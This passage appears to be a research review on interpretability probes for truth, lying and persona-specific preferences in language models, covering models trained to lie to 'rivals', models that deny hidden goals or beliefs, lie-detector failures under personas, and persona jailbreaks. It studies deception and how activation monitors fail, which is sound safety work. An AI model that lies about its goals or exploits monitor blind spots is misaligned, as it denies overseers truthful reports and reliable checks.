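| Rival | 1 | 0 |

Suppose a researcher trains a truth probe only on ally trials, because those are the ones where the model should be truthful. The true bit and the prescribed answer are the same in every example, so a probe trained to predict one would have the same training data as a probe trained to predict the other, and would end up with the same weights. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. Testing the probe on more ally trials doesn't help distinguish the two, because the labels agree there too.

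On rival trials the two labels are opposites, and this fixes how the probe's two AUROCs are related. The AUROC for the true bit is the chance that a random trial with bit 1 scores higher than a random trial with bit 0, counting ties as half. If *s₁* and *s₀* are the two scores,

*AUROC for the true bit = P(s₁ > s₀) + ½P(s₁ = s₀)*.

Every rival trial with a true bit of 1 has a prescribed answer of 0, and vice versa. The AUROC for the prescribed answer therefore makes the same comparison the other way round:

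*AUROC for the prescribed answer = P(s₀ > s₁) + ½P(s₀ = s₁)*.

The two lines cover every possible outcome once, so they add up to 1. For example, suppose two rival trials with bit 1 score 1 and 3, and two with bit 0 score 2 and 4. The bit-1 trial scores higher in one of the four pairs (3 against 2), so the AUROC is 0.25 for the true bit and 0.75 for the prescribed answer.

This holds for any model and any probe, because it depends only on the labels. A probe that scores 0.1 on rival trials when measured against the truth scores 0.9 when measured against the prescribed answer.

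### Training the probe on both kinds of trial

Jayabahu used reinforcement learning to train Gemma-2-9B to play the game, and the trained model lied on every rival trial. At the final layer, the probe fitted on ally trials averaged an AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit on rival trials across three training runs. A probe trained on both ally and rival trials, with the true bit as its label, scored 1.000 on the same activations, so they still encoded the true bit.

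In four trained models, the cosine between the two probes' directions was between 0.53 and 0.59, so the second probe is not just the first with its sign reversed. The second probe also could not have recovered the true bit from the prescribed answer and the user's role alone. A prescribed answer of 1 means that the bit is 1 for an ally but 0 for a rival, and no weighted sum of answer and role gets all four cases right. The activations must also contain something else, such as the bit itself.

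The probe trained on both kinds of trial had about 700 examples and the ally-fitted probe had about 350, so some of the improvement could come from the extra data. Jayabahu also didn't keep the jointly trained probe's scores on held-out ally trials, so we don't know whether its single direction ranked the bit correctly for both roles.

Aliasing doesn't always lead to a reversal. Versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B learned to give rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, which made them wrong about half the time. Probes fitted on their ally trials scored 0.815 and 0.969 on rival trials. A probe that tracked the prescribed answer would have scored near 0, and one that tracked only the model's actual answer would have scored about 0.5, so these probes mostly followed the true bit. The same training labels can therefore produce probes that track different things in different models.

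### Refitted and frozen probes can disagree

A researcher comparing several prompts can train a new probe for each one or reuse a single probe. Jayabahu tested both options on Llama-3.1-8B, keeping the model's weights fixed and using 15 wordings of an instruction about how to treat rivals. Probes refitted on the ally trials for each wording had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000 on rival trials. A single probe, trained on one wording and then frozen, scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on the other 14.

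On one wording, the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen probe 0.986 on the same rival trials, though both had classified every held-out ally trial correctly. The activations were identical, so the difference can only come from the probes. The rate of lying doesn't explain the low score either, because two wordings produced lies to rivals at almost the same rate, about 80%, but their refitted probes scored 0.998 and 0.080.

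Frozen probes are not always better, however. In another version of the game, the model had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities. A frozen direction trained on stated bits fell to 0.282 on this task, while a refitted probe reached 1.000. Jayabahu recommends reporting both.

The two approaches sometimes agree. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) trains models with a lie detector that reads the original model's activations, and also trains and tests a second detector on the newly trained model's activations. The two detectors gave the same estimates of undetected deception, within error, for Llama models of 8 and 70 billion parameters.

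If even a refitted probe does worse, the new context may simply contain less information. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, demonstrates this with small transformers that estimate an effect from a set of simulated studies. He compares each probe's *R²*, the share of variation it explains, with two reference points. The floor is the best *R²* possible from a simple part of the input, and the ceiling is the best possible from all of it. The fraction of the available range that the probe recovers is

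*(probe R² − floor) / (ceiling − floor)*.

When Garg changed the kind of data, the probe's *R²* fell from 0.64 to 0.40. The ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, and the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09. The probe covered 0.63/0.81 = 0.78 of the range from floor to ceiling before the change and 0.31/0.38 = 0.82 after it, so the lower score did not show that the representation had got worse. Garg also re-examined four well-known probing studies of language models, including one on truth, using the input text alone to set the floor. Some of the studies' claims held up, but the text largely explained others.

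### What the game leaves open

The game is very simple, with a single-token answer. Because the prompt states the bit, the probe that scored 1.000 may only be reading a copy of the prompt. The version in which the model must compare two quantities partly addresses this. One prompt gives the lengths of two queues and says that the bit is 1 if the first is shorter. In Gemma-2-9B, a probe trained on both kinds of trial stayed at chance up to layer 16 and reached 1.000 by layer 24, whereas a stated bit was readable by layer 4. The delay suggests that the probe was reading something the model had computed. However, that model had been instructed to lie, not trained to, and in one run it lied on only 54.5% of rival trials. Three attempts to train models to play this version by reinforcement learning failed.

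Jayabahu tested whether the bit could be decoded, and the few steering experiments give little evidence about whether the model used it. In the Gemma model that always lied to rivals, steering along the direction trained on both kinds of trial made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful. In a model instructed to lie, the same kind of direction measured the true bit better than the ally-fitted direction but changed the answers less. Jayabahu also doesn't claim that aliasing explains the below-chance scores other researchers have reported. The results show only that such a score isn't enough to conclude that a model no longer encodes the truth.

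### True and false answers from the same persona

Von Klinski and colleagues found similar ambiguities in probes proposed as lie detectors. Their dataset has 8,916 responses from three models, covering 1,486 yes/no questions and 15 personas whose beliefs contradict the facts. The personas include present-day people such as an astrologer, fictional characters such as a Party member from *1984*, and historical figures such as a medieval physician. Each model answered each question once as the default assistant and once as the persona. The researchers kept only questions that the assistant answered correctly and the persona answered wrongly.

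If each answer stays with the prompt that produced it, a probe can do well without measuring truth. All the false answers then follow a persona prompt and all the true ones follow "You are a helpful assistant", so the probe only has to detect the prompt. The researchers therefore also placed both the true and the false answers after the same persona prompt.

This removes one clue but sets truth against several other properties. For a flat-earther, "the Earth is round" is an unlikely thing to say, contradicts the character's beliefs and ignores the instruction to play the part. The researchers built a separate test for each property:

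- **Likelihood:** the model sees a quiz that awards points for wrong answers, along with many wrong answers that earned them. The next wrong answer becomes more likely than the right one.
- **Persona belief:** the prompt says that a character called Nora privately believes 7 × 6 is 13, but that the reply need not agree with her.
- **Compliance:** the prompt asks for a number in square brackets. The correct answer to 7 + 6 appears as "(13)" and a wrong one as "[11]".

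The table gives AUROCs for six probes on Llama 3.3 70B. A probe that measures truth should score near 1 in every column.

| Probe's training data | Separate prompts | Same persona prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts and forced-opposite answers (new probe) | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Facts in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
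| True and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| Role-play with a reason to be honest or to deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |

Most of these probes have similar scores in the first column and differ only when true and false answers share a prompt. The compliance test is the hardest. All but one of the earlier probes tested on Llama scored below chance on it, and the exception gave reversed scores on several other tests.

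*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) introduced the probe with the largest fall in the table, from 0.901 to 0.328. The model is asked whether its last answer was a lie, and the probe reads the activation at the yes or no that follows. The probe scored 0.991 when von Klinski and colleagues placed both answers after the default assistant prompt instead, so the fall isn't just a reaction to text that the model didn't write.

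Whether 0.328 is a failure depends on what the probe is supposed to measure. Von Klinski and colleagues define a lie as a statement that contradicts what the default assistant would say. But a flat-earther who says that the Earth is round believes that statement is false, so "yes, I lied" would be the right answer in character. The high score on the persona-belief test is only weak evidence against this explanation, because a note about one of Nora's private beliefs is a much lighter form of role-play. In the newer Gemma 4 31B, the same probe scored at least 0.99 on all three tests but still fell from 1.000 to 0.171 when the answers shared a persona prompt. Something other than the three tested properties must be involved in that drop, and the character's point of view is one candidate.

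### How forced-opposite examples help

In ordinary training facts, the true answer is usually also the likely one and the one that complies with the prompt. Forced-opposite examples separate truth from likelihood and compliance. In one, the system prompt tells the model to answer "No" to every question, and the user asks whether oxygen has the symbol O. The training set includes this exchange once with "Yes" as the model's reply and once with "No", and "Yes" is labelled true.

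A probe that relied on compliance would get this example wrong, because "No" follows the instruction. A probe that relied on likelihood would also get it wrong, because the models gave the instructed answer more than 99% of the two answers' combined probability. Training therefore favours a direction that separates true from false both with and without the instruction. Opposite-day training and Jayabahu's use of rival trials are based on the same idea.

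Von Klinski and colleagues checked that these examples made the difference by adding forced-opposite versions of the city and translation facts that the chat-format probe already used. The compliance score rose from 0.105 to 1.000, and the score with a shared persona prompt rose from 0.885 to 0.975. The rise in the compliance score is expected, because the new examples directly oppose compliance and truth. The rise in the persona score is better evidence, since the training data contained no personas.

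However, the probe scored lowest on fictional characters in all three models. For a wizard from the Harry Potter books, its AUROC on Gemma 3 27B was only 0.693 when the answers shared a prompt. The researchers suggest that models may have trouble separating facts about well-described fictional worlds from facts about the real one.

They also tested only single-turn conversations, so we don't know how the probe would behave in the long exchanges where Lampinen and colleagues found reversals. Even with opposite-day training, the probe in those exchanges could have tracked some property other than truth that goes with wrong answers in long conversations. To find out, researchers could collect labelled answers from inside several long conversations, train a probe on them together with answers from outside those conversations, and test it on a conversation about a new topic. If the new probe ranked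 right answers above wrong ones where the frozen probe did the opposite, the original reversal would not show that the model had lost the distinction. A failure would be weaker evidence of a change in the model, because the training set might still lack the right examples.

### Lie detectors on larger models and trained liars

A lie detector can also appear to fail because the model isn't lying. A model trained to say that the sky is green may come to represent that as true, or may repeat the sentence without representing it as true or false. Cooney and colleagues studied seven families of models trained to deceive, and found limited evidence that most held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding.

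They therefore trained 13 new models and checked each one's beliefs in its written reasoning. They trained one type to believe that the user was female. It used feminine forms when translating the user's sentences into French, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked. They kept only replies whose reasoning showed the hidden belief.

They compared these models with models that had simply been told to lie. The table gives the median results for three detectors. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies detected and the share of honest replies correctly classified as honest, so guessing gives 0.5.

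| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on honest and deceptive instructions | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Classifier using answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

A fourth detector, a language model that read the reasoning, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the trained models. It had an advantage because the researchers had selected replies whose reasoning revealed the belief.

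The first probe's AUROC of 0.75 is well above chance, even though its balanced accuracy is 0.52. It still tended to score lies higher than honest replies, but most scores fell on the same side of the cut-off, which the researchers had set to flag 1% of ordinary replies. At least part of the failure therefore comes from the cut-off, not the probe's direction.

The researchers trained new detectors on each model, so an outdated direction can't explain the drop. They also prompted the original models to keep the same secret about the user's gender. The "Did you lie?" probe still worked well on these prompted models (0.85), so the further training probably caused its drop. The other two detectors did poorly even on the prompted models, which suggests that they can't detect this kind of lie.

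Lies told on request don't seem to be harder to detect in larger models. Across 31 models with between 2 billion and 1 trillion parameters, all four detectors did better on more capable models, with rank correlations from 0.41 to 0.71. But these results may not carry over to other lies. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, the detector scored 0.90 to 1.00 at separating instructed lies from truthful replies, but only 0.53 to 0.72 on lies the model had not been instructed to tell.

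More recent results on trained models are better. *Telling FIBS* (2026) reports a median AUROC of 0.91 for a probe on eight models that denied having a hidden goal. One of those models had a hidden goal with enterprise users but none with free users. The probe separated the model's denials to enterprise users from its honest answers almost perfectly (AUROC 0.997). The model's denials to free users were true, yet the AUROC for them was still 0.745. A probe that responded only to lying about the goal should have scored about 0.5 there, so part of the high score probably comes from something else, such as the subject of the question.

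### Is there one truth direction or many?

A probe can also fail in a new setting because the model represents truth along a different direction there. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) used 50 examples per task to find directions that separate right from wrong answers to general science questions, school biology questions and questions about common misconceptions. They found that all the cosines between these directions were below 0.15 in absolute value in two small models, and concluded that models use independent directions for different kinds of correctness.

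But low cosines are weak evidence that two probes measure different things. Suppose two probes have directions (1, 10) and (1, −10). They look almost opposite, with a cosine of −0.98, but they rank every example identically if activations vary only in their first entry. Armstrong and colleagues found something similar. Their direction from the general science questions also worked on related subjects in the dataset that supplied the biology questions, outperforming the model's own answer probabilities by 6 to 20 percentage points, although it failed on common misconceptions.

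Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, correct for this by weighting the cosine by how much activations actually vary:

*wₐᵀΣw_b / √(wₐᵀΣwₐ · w_bᵀΣw_b)*,

where *Σ* is the covariance of the test activations. In the example above, the weighted cosine is 1. Across pairs of datasets, it accounted for 98% of the variation in how well a probe trained on one worked on the other, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. The improvement is not surprising, because the weighted cosine is the same thing as the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data.

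Ying and colleagues think that models have both general and specific truth directions. In Llama 3.3 70B, probes transferred well between statements true by definition, by observation, by logic, in fiction or in ethics, but they mostly failed to detect sycophantic lies, in which the model gave up its own answer to agree with the user. A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on each of them. So when a probe fails to transfer from one dataset to another, the two may still share a direction that neither dataset alone was enough to find.

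But what that shared direction measures depends on the labels. In one dataset, the model is asked to pretend to be a dishonest person, and Ying and colleagues count true statements as lies because those statements go against the request. A probe trained on this dataset had an AUROC of about 0.28 on the ordinary statements. Labelling the training statements by literal truth instead would have flipped the probe's sign and given an AUROC of about 0.72. Ying and colleagues' general direction is therefore closer to "honest, given what the user asked for" than to the factual truth that Jayabahu and von Klinski and colleagues try to measure.

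The answer can also depend on the layer and the prompt. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi trained probes on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" (*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, 2026). In layers 4 to 10 of Llama-3.1-8B, these probes were almost perfect on similar statements but had an AUROC near 0 on versions with "not". By the middle layers, they worked on both. The early probes may have detected whether the city and country belong together, which makes an ordinary statement true and a negated one false. A researcher who looked only at an early layer would see the probe reverse even though what the model knows hadn't changed.

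Putting "Is the following correct?" before the statement also changed the truth direction for simple facts, making it almost perpendicular to the original in some layers. Yet such instructions made some probes transfer better. Probes trained on sums with two operations generalised only weakly to simple facts without an instruction, but reached an average AUROC of 0.96 when one was added.

The most general direction may not be the most useful for predicting behaviour. Ying and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B along specific directions and a general one while it compared right and wrong answers to factual questions. On average, the specific directions raised the log-probability of the right answer relative to the wrong one by 0.05, and the general direction lowered it by 0.07. These effects are small, since 0.05 changes the ratio of the two probabilities by only about 5%. The researchers suggest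 the general direction did worse because it mixes factual truth with sycophancy, which the factual questions did not involve.

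## Do different personas share the same internal representations?

A model that can speak as an assistant, a mathematician or a villain might use the same representations for all three and change only their contents, or it might encode a concept such as value differently for each character. This difference affects whether a probe fitted to the default assistant still works when the model plays another character. Beckmann and Butlin suggest that personas mostly share circuitry, because a model of fixed size can represent more if it reserves only a few directions for the differences between characters.

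### From choices to a preference vector

Gilg and colleagues studied preferences, which can differ sharply between personas. They had Gemma 3 27B choose between pairs of tasks and fitted utilities to its choices. The 6,000 tasks came from five public collections and included everyday requests to ChatGPT, competition mathematics and harmful requests.

*Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, an earlier report on the same project, used about 15 comparisons per task and sampled pairs with close estimated utilities more often. Each persona's utility scale has an arbitrary zero and unit, so the researchers compare personas by the correlation (*r*) between their utilities.

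The ridge probe reads activations from prompts that contain a single task and no choice, so a task's score can't depend on what it was compared with. On held-out tasks, the scores correlated with the utilities at about 0.83 to 0.87 in Gemma, depending on the test set. In Qwen 3.5 122B, a larger model that uses only some of its weights for each token, the correlation was 0.946. Gilg and colleagues call the probe's direction a preference vector.

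### Does the score follow a change of character?

If the probe only recognised kinds of task, its scores shouldn't follow the model's preferences when the character changes. The researchers wrote a ten-sentence biography and changed one sentence, so that the character is fascinated by talks on AI in one version and finds them dull in the other. Both versions mention AI, so matching words between the biography and the task can't explain a difference in score. Of 50 tasks, the one about the changed interest had the largest difference between versions in 36 of 40 comparisons on Gemma and 26 of 28 on Qwen.

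The scores also followed preferences when a prompt gave the model reasons both to like and to dislike a task, such as a mathematics problem about cheese for a model told that it loves cheese but hates mathematics. Across tasks involving a subject or task type named in such prompts, changes in the score correlated with changes in the model's choices at 0.88.

A harder test used Damien Kross, a character who enjoys cruelty and is disgusted by constructive tasks. The researchers paired about 500 harmful prompts with benign rewrites and measured the probe's score at the end of a prefilled reply. The harmful-minus-benign difference was −4.52 when Gemma spoke as the assistant and +1.15 when it spoke as Kross. With the comparison probe on a text encoder's vectors, the difference did not change sign.

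This reversal occurred only in Gemma and only at the end of the model's turn. At the end of the user's turn in Gemma, and at both positions in Qwen, the gap between harmful and benign prompts narrowed but didn't reverse. The prompt for a third character, an AI called Aura that believes it has feelings, also narrowed the gap without reversing it.

The same preference probe also separated true claims from false ones, but the direction depended on the persona. In Gemma, at the end of the user's turn, it scored true claims 1.9 standard deviations above false ones under the assistant persona and 1.84 below them under a compulsive liar persona. Truth probes, by contrast, mostly scored true answers above false ones when a persona prompt was present. The preference probe seems to track something closer to what the current character would favour, which for a liar is the false claim.

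### Does a probe fitted to one persona work on another?

Gilg and colleagues measured the preferences of 15 candidate characters and sampled from different clusters to get a varied set. The final seven were the assistant, the evil character, a mathematician, a power-seeking strategist, a contrarian, a slacker and Aura. They fitted a probe to each character and tested it on the other six.

For each pair, they compared the probe's accuracy with the correlation between the two personas' utilities. This correlation is a baseline, roughly how well a probe would do if it only repeated the preferences of the persona it was trained on. Probes beat the baseline for all 42 ordered pairs. For example, the assistant's and the evil character's utilities correlated at −0.146, but the assistant-trained probe predicted the evil character's utilities at *r* = 0.243.

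So some information is shared, but a correlation of 0.243 accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the evil character's utilities. The average correlation across all pairs was higher, at about 0.44. For pairs that didn't include the assistant, the probe's predictions correlated at 0.674 with the preferences of the persona it was trained on and at only 0.43 with those of the persona it was meant to predict. The predictions weren't biased towards the assistant in particular, since the leftover part of them resembled the mathematician's preferences slightly more than the assistant's.

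Transfer between personas also depended on which one the probe was trained on. The contrarian's probe worked best on other personas even though it was the least accurate on its own, and the slacker's showed the opposite pattern. A probe can apparently do well on one persona by using cues that don't carry over to others. Training on several personas improved transfer. With the total held at 2,000 tasks, the average correlation on an unseen persona rose from 0.49 with one training persona to 0.71 with four.

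The result for the evil character depends on the set-up. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* tested the same character with an assistant probe fitted at a slightly different token and layer, and reported a correlation of −0.16. A probe trained on a milder villain reached a correlation of 0.68 on the same character. The model therefore encoded the evil character's preferences in a form that another persona's probe could detect, although the assistant's probe at that position failed to detect them.

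Fine-tuned characters give mixed results. A probe fitted to the ordinary Llama 3.1 8B beat the baseline on all 11 character-trained versions, though the researchers picked the best layer for each. They also fine-tuned Qwen 3.5 122B to be a sadist. A probe fitted to the assistant scored −0.10 on the sadist's utilities, and one fitted to the sadist scored 0.05 on the assistant's. Each probe worked on its own persona (0.94 for the assistant and 0.71 for the sadist), so both sets of preferences were decodable, but not along a shared direction.

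### Does the vector control choices?

Gilg and colleagues steered Gemma's choice between two tasks by adding the preference vector at the words of one task and subtracting it at the words of the other, using a probe fitted at layer 23. Varying the strength up to 6% of the typical length of an activation moved the chance of choosing a given task from about 0.01 to 0.99. The vector came from the assistant, but it gave nearly full control under every prompted persona. They chose the 6% limit after seeing the results, so the exact range is exploratory. When they steered only one of the two tasks, the probability moved by about half.

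In the earlier report, steering with a layer-31 probe moved choices by only about 17 percentage points. Random vectors had no effect on average.

Steering shows that the model responds to the same vector whichever character it is playing, but not that each character's preferences normally depend on that vector. Adding the vector to the activations on a task's words might mark that task as the one to do next, whether or not the character prefers it. The evidence linking the vector to a character's actual preferences comes from the probe's predictions, which were much weaker for the evil character than the steering effect.

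### Is it only compliance with the persona prompt?

The vector may represent how well something fits the persona prompt rather than how much the character wants it. This is plausible because a vector that strengthened obedience to the prompt would produce the pattern seen when steering in open-ended conversation. When Gemma had the evil prompt, positive steering raised a judge's rating of how evil its replies to questions about itself were from 3.14 to 4.9. With the assistant persona, the rating stayed at the bottom of the scale.

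Gilg and colleagues reply that they could steer the evil character into choosing benign tasks, against its instructions. The choice followed whichever task they steered, whereas a vector that simply increased obedience should have favoured the harmful task wherever they applied a positive push. Moving the persona prompt to an earlier turn hardly weakened the effect, narrowing the range for the evil character from 0.06–0.94 to 0.10–0.90.

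They also point to the character-trained Llama models, which had no persona prompt to obey, and to the conflicting prompts about cheese and mathematics, which included no instruction on how to trade one off against the other. Finally, they trained the original probe without a persona prompt, though they admit that a compliance feature could still correlate with the assistant's preferences.

These replies work well against the objection that the vector represents a general tendency to obey. They work less well if the vector marks a particular task as the one the context calls for, because adding that mark to a benign task could make even the evil character choose it. Gilg and colleagues accept that they haven't ruled out every explanation based on instruction following or on how salient a task is.

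### Why do reading and steering work best at different layers?

The researchers could read preferences best at about layers 26 to 35, but steering worked mainly at layers 17 to 26 and had almost no effect above layer 35. They investigated this with activation patching, running a pair of tasks in one order, saving the activation at the marker that ends the user's turn, and inserting it into a run with the tasks in the opposite order. If that activation carries the choice, the model should switch its choice.

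Patching a single layer had almost no effect up to layer 24, switched more than half of the choices at layers 28 to 34, and switched almost none from layer 35 on. This suggests that the model evaluates each task at the task's own words in the earlier layers, then collects the result at the closing marker, where later layers read it. Steering the task's words after that is too late. The preference can still be decoded at the marker in the last layers, but changing it there no longer affects the answer. Gilg and colleagues call this evidence tentative.

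The activation seems to hold both the position of the chosen task and its identity. Patching all layers at once in a selected set of prompts switched about 84% of choices. When the researchers replaced both tasks with unrelated ones, the rate fell to 31%, and they attribute these remaining switches to position. When they renamed the options from "A" and "B" to "1" and "2", the rate was 75%.

However, the model can choose without the preference vector. Removing that direction from every token left 98–99% of Gemma's choices unchanged, even at layer 23. Removing a random direction changed more, between about 4% and 25%. The researchers conclude that many directions contribute to the choice. They also consider that one direction among 5,376 may be too small a part of the activation to matter, but this doesn't easily explain why removing a random direction changed more choices.

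In Qwen 3.5 122B, a pilot with ten pairs of tasks found almost no steering effect at any of six layers. At the layer where the probe predicted utilities best, the change in choice was 0.06, compared with 0.94 in Gemma. Increasing the steering strength up to 40-fold produced no clear trend.

### What changes when researchers refit vectors under each persona?

Fitting a new vector for each persona is a more direct test of whether the encoding changes than applying one persona's probe to another, as in the work above. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* (2026) extracts vectors for traits such as assertiveness from the default assistant, then again while the model plays other characters. The vectors differ in ways that are consistent across traits and personas. These differences correspond to changes in how steering affects behaviour and how well probes work, so the paper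 warns that steering and probes may work less well when the model isn't acting as the standard assistant.

A difference between two vectors could come partly from estimation noise. In *Persona Perspectives*, Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) tested whether such differences follow the content of the persona. They told Llama 3.1 8B to respond as an American liberal or conservative, and under each prompt built 33 axes, such as good–bad and soft–hard. Each axis is the average difference between ten pairs of opposite words. Without a persona, the liberal–conservative axis was nearly perpendicular to the good–bad axis. Under the liberal persona, "liberal" pointed partly towards "good" (cosine 0.39), and under the conservative persona it pointed partly towards "bad" (−0.47).

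Noise is unlikely to explain this. The differences between the two personas were similar across eight models (average correlation 0.84). They also resembled the differences between word vectors trained on liberal and conservative texts (0.64). Most relationships held under both personas, though. For example, kind–cruel remained close to good–bad.

Kozlowski and colleagues then steered along one axis and measured the effect on another. For instance, they pushed the model towards "hard" while it judged whether a word was more associated with "good" or "bad". They tested how well the angles between axes predicted this effect, which they call a spillover. The table gives the correlations.

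| Persona used to measure the angles | Spillovers under liberal persona | Spillovers under conservative persona |
|---|---|---|
| Same persona | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Helpful assistant | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| Opposite persona | 0.44 | 0.57 |

A persona's own angles predicted its behaviour best, so the refitted axes captured something that the assistant's axes missed. But even the opposite persona's angles predicted much of the effect, as expected if most of the structure is shared. The researchers steered at the last token of the prompt, which directly produces the answer, so the experiment provides little evidence about how the axes affect one another earlier in the computation.

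They also applied frozen probes for truth and morality that had been trained without a persona. On ordinary statements, nearly all the probes remained accurate under both personas. On disputed questions, the scores changed with the persona. For moral positions usually held by conservatives, the median probability of "acceptable" was 3–21% under the liberal persona and 67–97% under the conservative one, depending on the probe. As in the long conversations about consciousness and chakras, the scores changed most on questions where the context favoured a particular answer.

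The probe results also matched some limits of the role-play. When the model played the conservative persona, it rarely denied climate change, and the probes still scored many conservative factual claims as untrue.

### Do probes work better in coordinates built from personas?

If characters share some structure, researchers might use it to build better probes. Mahadik and Skapars tried this by building persona coordinates for deception, following the method behind the Assistant Axis. They built similar axes for sycophancy from the default assistant, five characters such as a flatterer and a yes-man, and five others such as a critic and a sceptic.

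They tested the probes on five deception datasets and five sycophancy datasets in Llama 3.2 3B. The gains on unfamiliar datasets were largest where the original probe had transferred badly, and some probes got worse on new examples from the dataset they were trained on. Both results make sense if the persona axes keep what the datasets have in common and discard cues useful in only one.

Axes built from both kinds of character also helped probes transfer between deception and sycophancy. Probes still transferred poorly between two groups of sycophancy datasets, though persona coordinates reduced the problem. Mahadik and Skapars say the two groups could reflect different states in the model or the way they built the axes. The experiment doesn't test whether a probe still works when the character changes, because the researchers split their data by dataset, not by persona.

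### How can representations be shared and persona-specific at once?

To see how these results fit together, suppose an activation has one entry for how much the current character wants a task and another for how harmless the task is, regardless of who is speaking. The assistant wants harmless tasks, so the two entries always agree and a ridge probe uses both. The evil character wants harmful tasks, so for him the entries disagree.

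| Task and persona | Activation | Assistant's probe (2, 1) | Evil character's probe (2, −1) | Probe trained on both (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign, assistant | (2, 1) | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Harmful, assistant | (−2, −1) | −5 | −3 | −2 |
| Benign, evil | (−2, 1) | −3 | −5 | −2 |
| Harmful, evil | (2, −1) | 3 | 5 | 2 |

The assistant's probe ranks the evil character's preferences correctly, but the gap between his scores is smaller than the gap between the assistant's. Probes fitted separately to each character have a cosine similarity of only 0.6, although the same entry encodes what each character wants. Training one probe on both characters recovers that entry, because harmlessness no longer predicts the utility. If harmlessness had varied more than wanting, with activations such as (1, 2), the assistant's probe would still have ranked benign tasks higher under the evil character.

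In real activations, shifts in preference between personas involve at least two directions. Gilg and colleagues removed the preference vector and fitted a second one, which tracked other personas' utilities almost as well as the first (median correlation 0.55, compared with 0.58), even though it had failed on unseen topics.

A persona prompt can also shift all activations by the same amount, which makes a frozen classifier less accurate even though the concept's direction hasn't changed. In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) trained a probe on Gemma 2 9B to distinguish three motives for agreeing with a user: warmth, flattery and fear of conflict. Persona prompts supplied the motives in training, but the 60 test scenarios had no persona prompt and supplied them through the situation alone. At its best layer, the frozen probe was right 45% of the time, compared with 33%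 by chance. After the researchers centred and rescaled each set of activations separately, it was right 81.7% of the time.

This kind of shift can't explain the weak transfer between preference probes, because it would add the same number to every task's score, which doesn't change a correlation. It also didn't explain everything in the sycophancy study, because the directions separating the three motives were only weakly aligned between the two settings (cosine 0.08–0.12).

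Other work also finds a mixture of shared and distinct structure. *Many Are My Names* (2026) breaks activations down into features, each active on only some inputs. Features that produce the assistant's characteristic traits were active, on average, in 82% of samples from the assistant and 57% of samples from role-played characters. *Localizing Persona Representations in LLMs* (2025) reports that personas differ strongly only in the last third of a model's layers, so how much sharing researchers find may depend on which layers they examine.

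Whether personas share a representation may also depend on the concept. When Sturgeon and colleagues refitted truth probes to 30 fine-tuned personas, the new directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.97 with the original. Gilg and colleagues' preference probes had an average cosine similarity of only 0.09 between personas. The gap is partly due to the labels, because the same statements were true for every persona, while utilities differed between personas.

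Larger models may also have the capacity to keep characters more separate. Gilg and colleagues suggest this as an explanation for the failed transfer to the fine-tuned sadist. But that model differed from Gemma in architecture as well as size, and its persona came partly from training. Testing the same prompted and fine-tuned characters in several sizes of one model family would show which of these differences matters.

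## Do shifts in activations predict shifts in behaviour during a conversation?

Activations are useful for monitoring a conversation if they predict the model's next behaviour better than the text does. Few studies test this directly, and they differ in whether they predict a single answer, a turn, or an average over many conversations.

### From persona vectors to the Assistant Axis

The Assistant Axis, which measures how close a model is to its default persona, builds on persona vectors, a method from a 2025 Anthropic paper that measures one trait at a time, such as sycophancy. *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2026) uses a typical version. For each trait, the researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 40 questions and five pairs of system prompts, with one prompt in each pair asking for the trait and the other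 for its opposite. A second language model then filtered the 400 replies, removing those that didn't show what the prompt had asked for. The trait's vector is the difference between the mean activations for replies with the trait and those for replies with its opposite.

Lu and colleagues computed the Assistant Axis for Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B in the same way, from the difference between the default assistant and the average role. They scored each reply by averaging its activations and projecting the result onto this axis. A high score means the model is close to its default persona.

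Steering along the axis changed how the models behaved. When the researchers told Qwen that it was a debugger and asked its name, it normally replied that it was Qwen, but it introduced itself as Alex Carter, an experienced software developer, when they steered it away from the assistant. Steering towards the assistant reduced harmful replies to jailbreaks that assign the model a persona. Without steering, these jailbreaks succeeded 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, depending on the model.

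### Which conversations move a model along the axis?

Lu and colleagues had other language models play the user in 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects. The scores stayed near the default for coding and writing. They fell in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical discussions about AI, where Lampinen and colleagues also found reversed truth readings. The pattern was the same in all three models, whichever model played the user.

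Lu and colleagues call this persona drift, but the user's latest message seems to matter more than gradual movement. They converted 15,000 user messages per model into vectors with a text encoder and used them to predict the score of the next reply. The vectors explained 53–77% of the variation in the score, but only 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since the previous reply. Earlier turns may still matter, because a message late in a conversation reflects what came before it, and the regression didn't test how much adding the previous score would improve the prediction.

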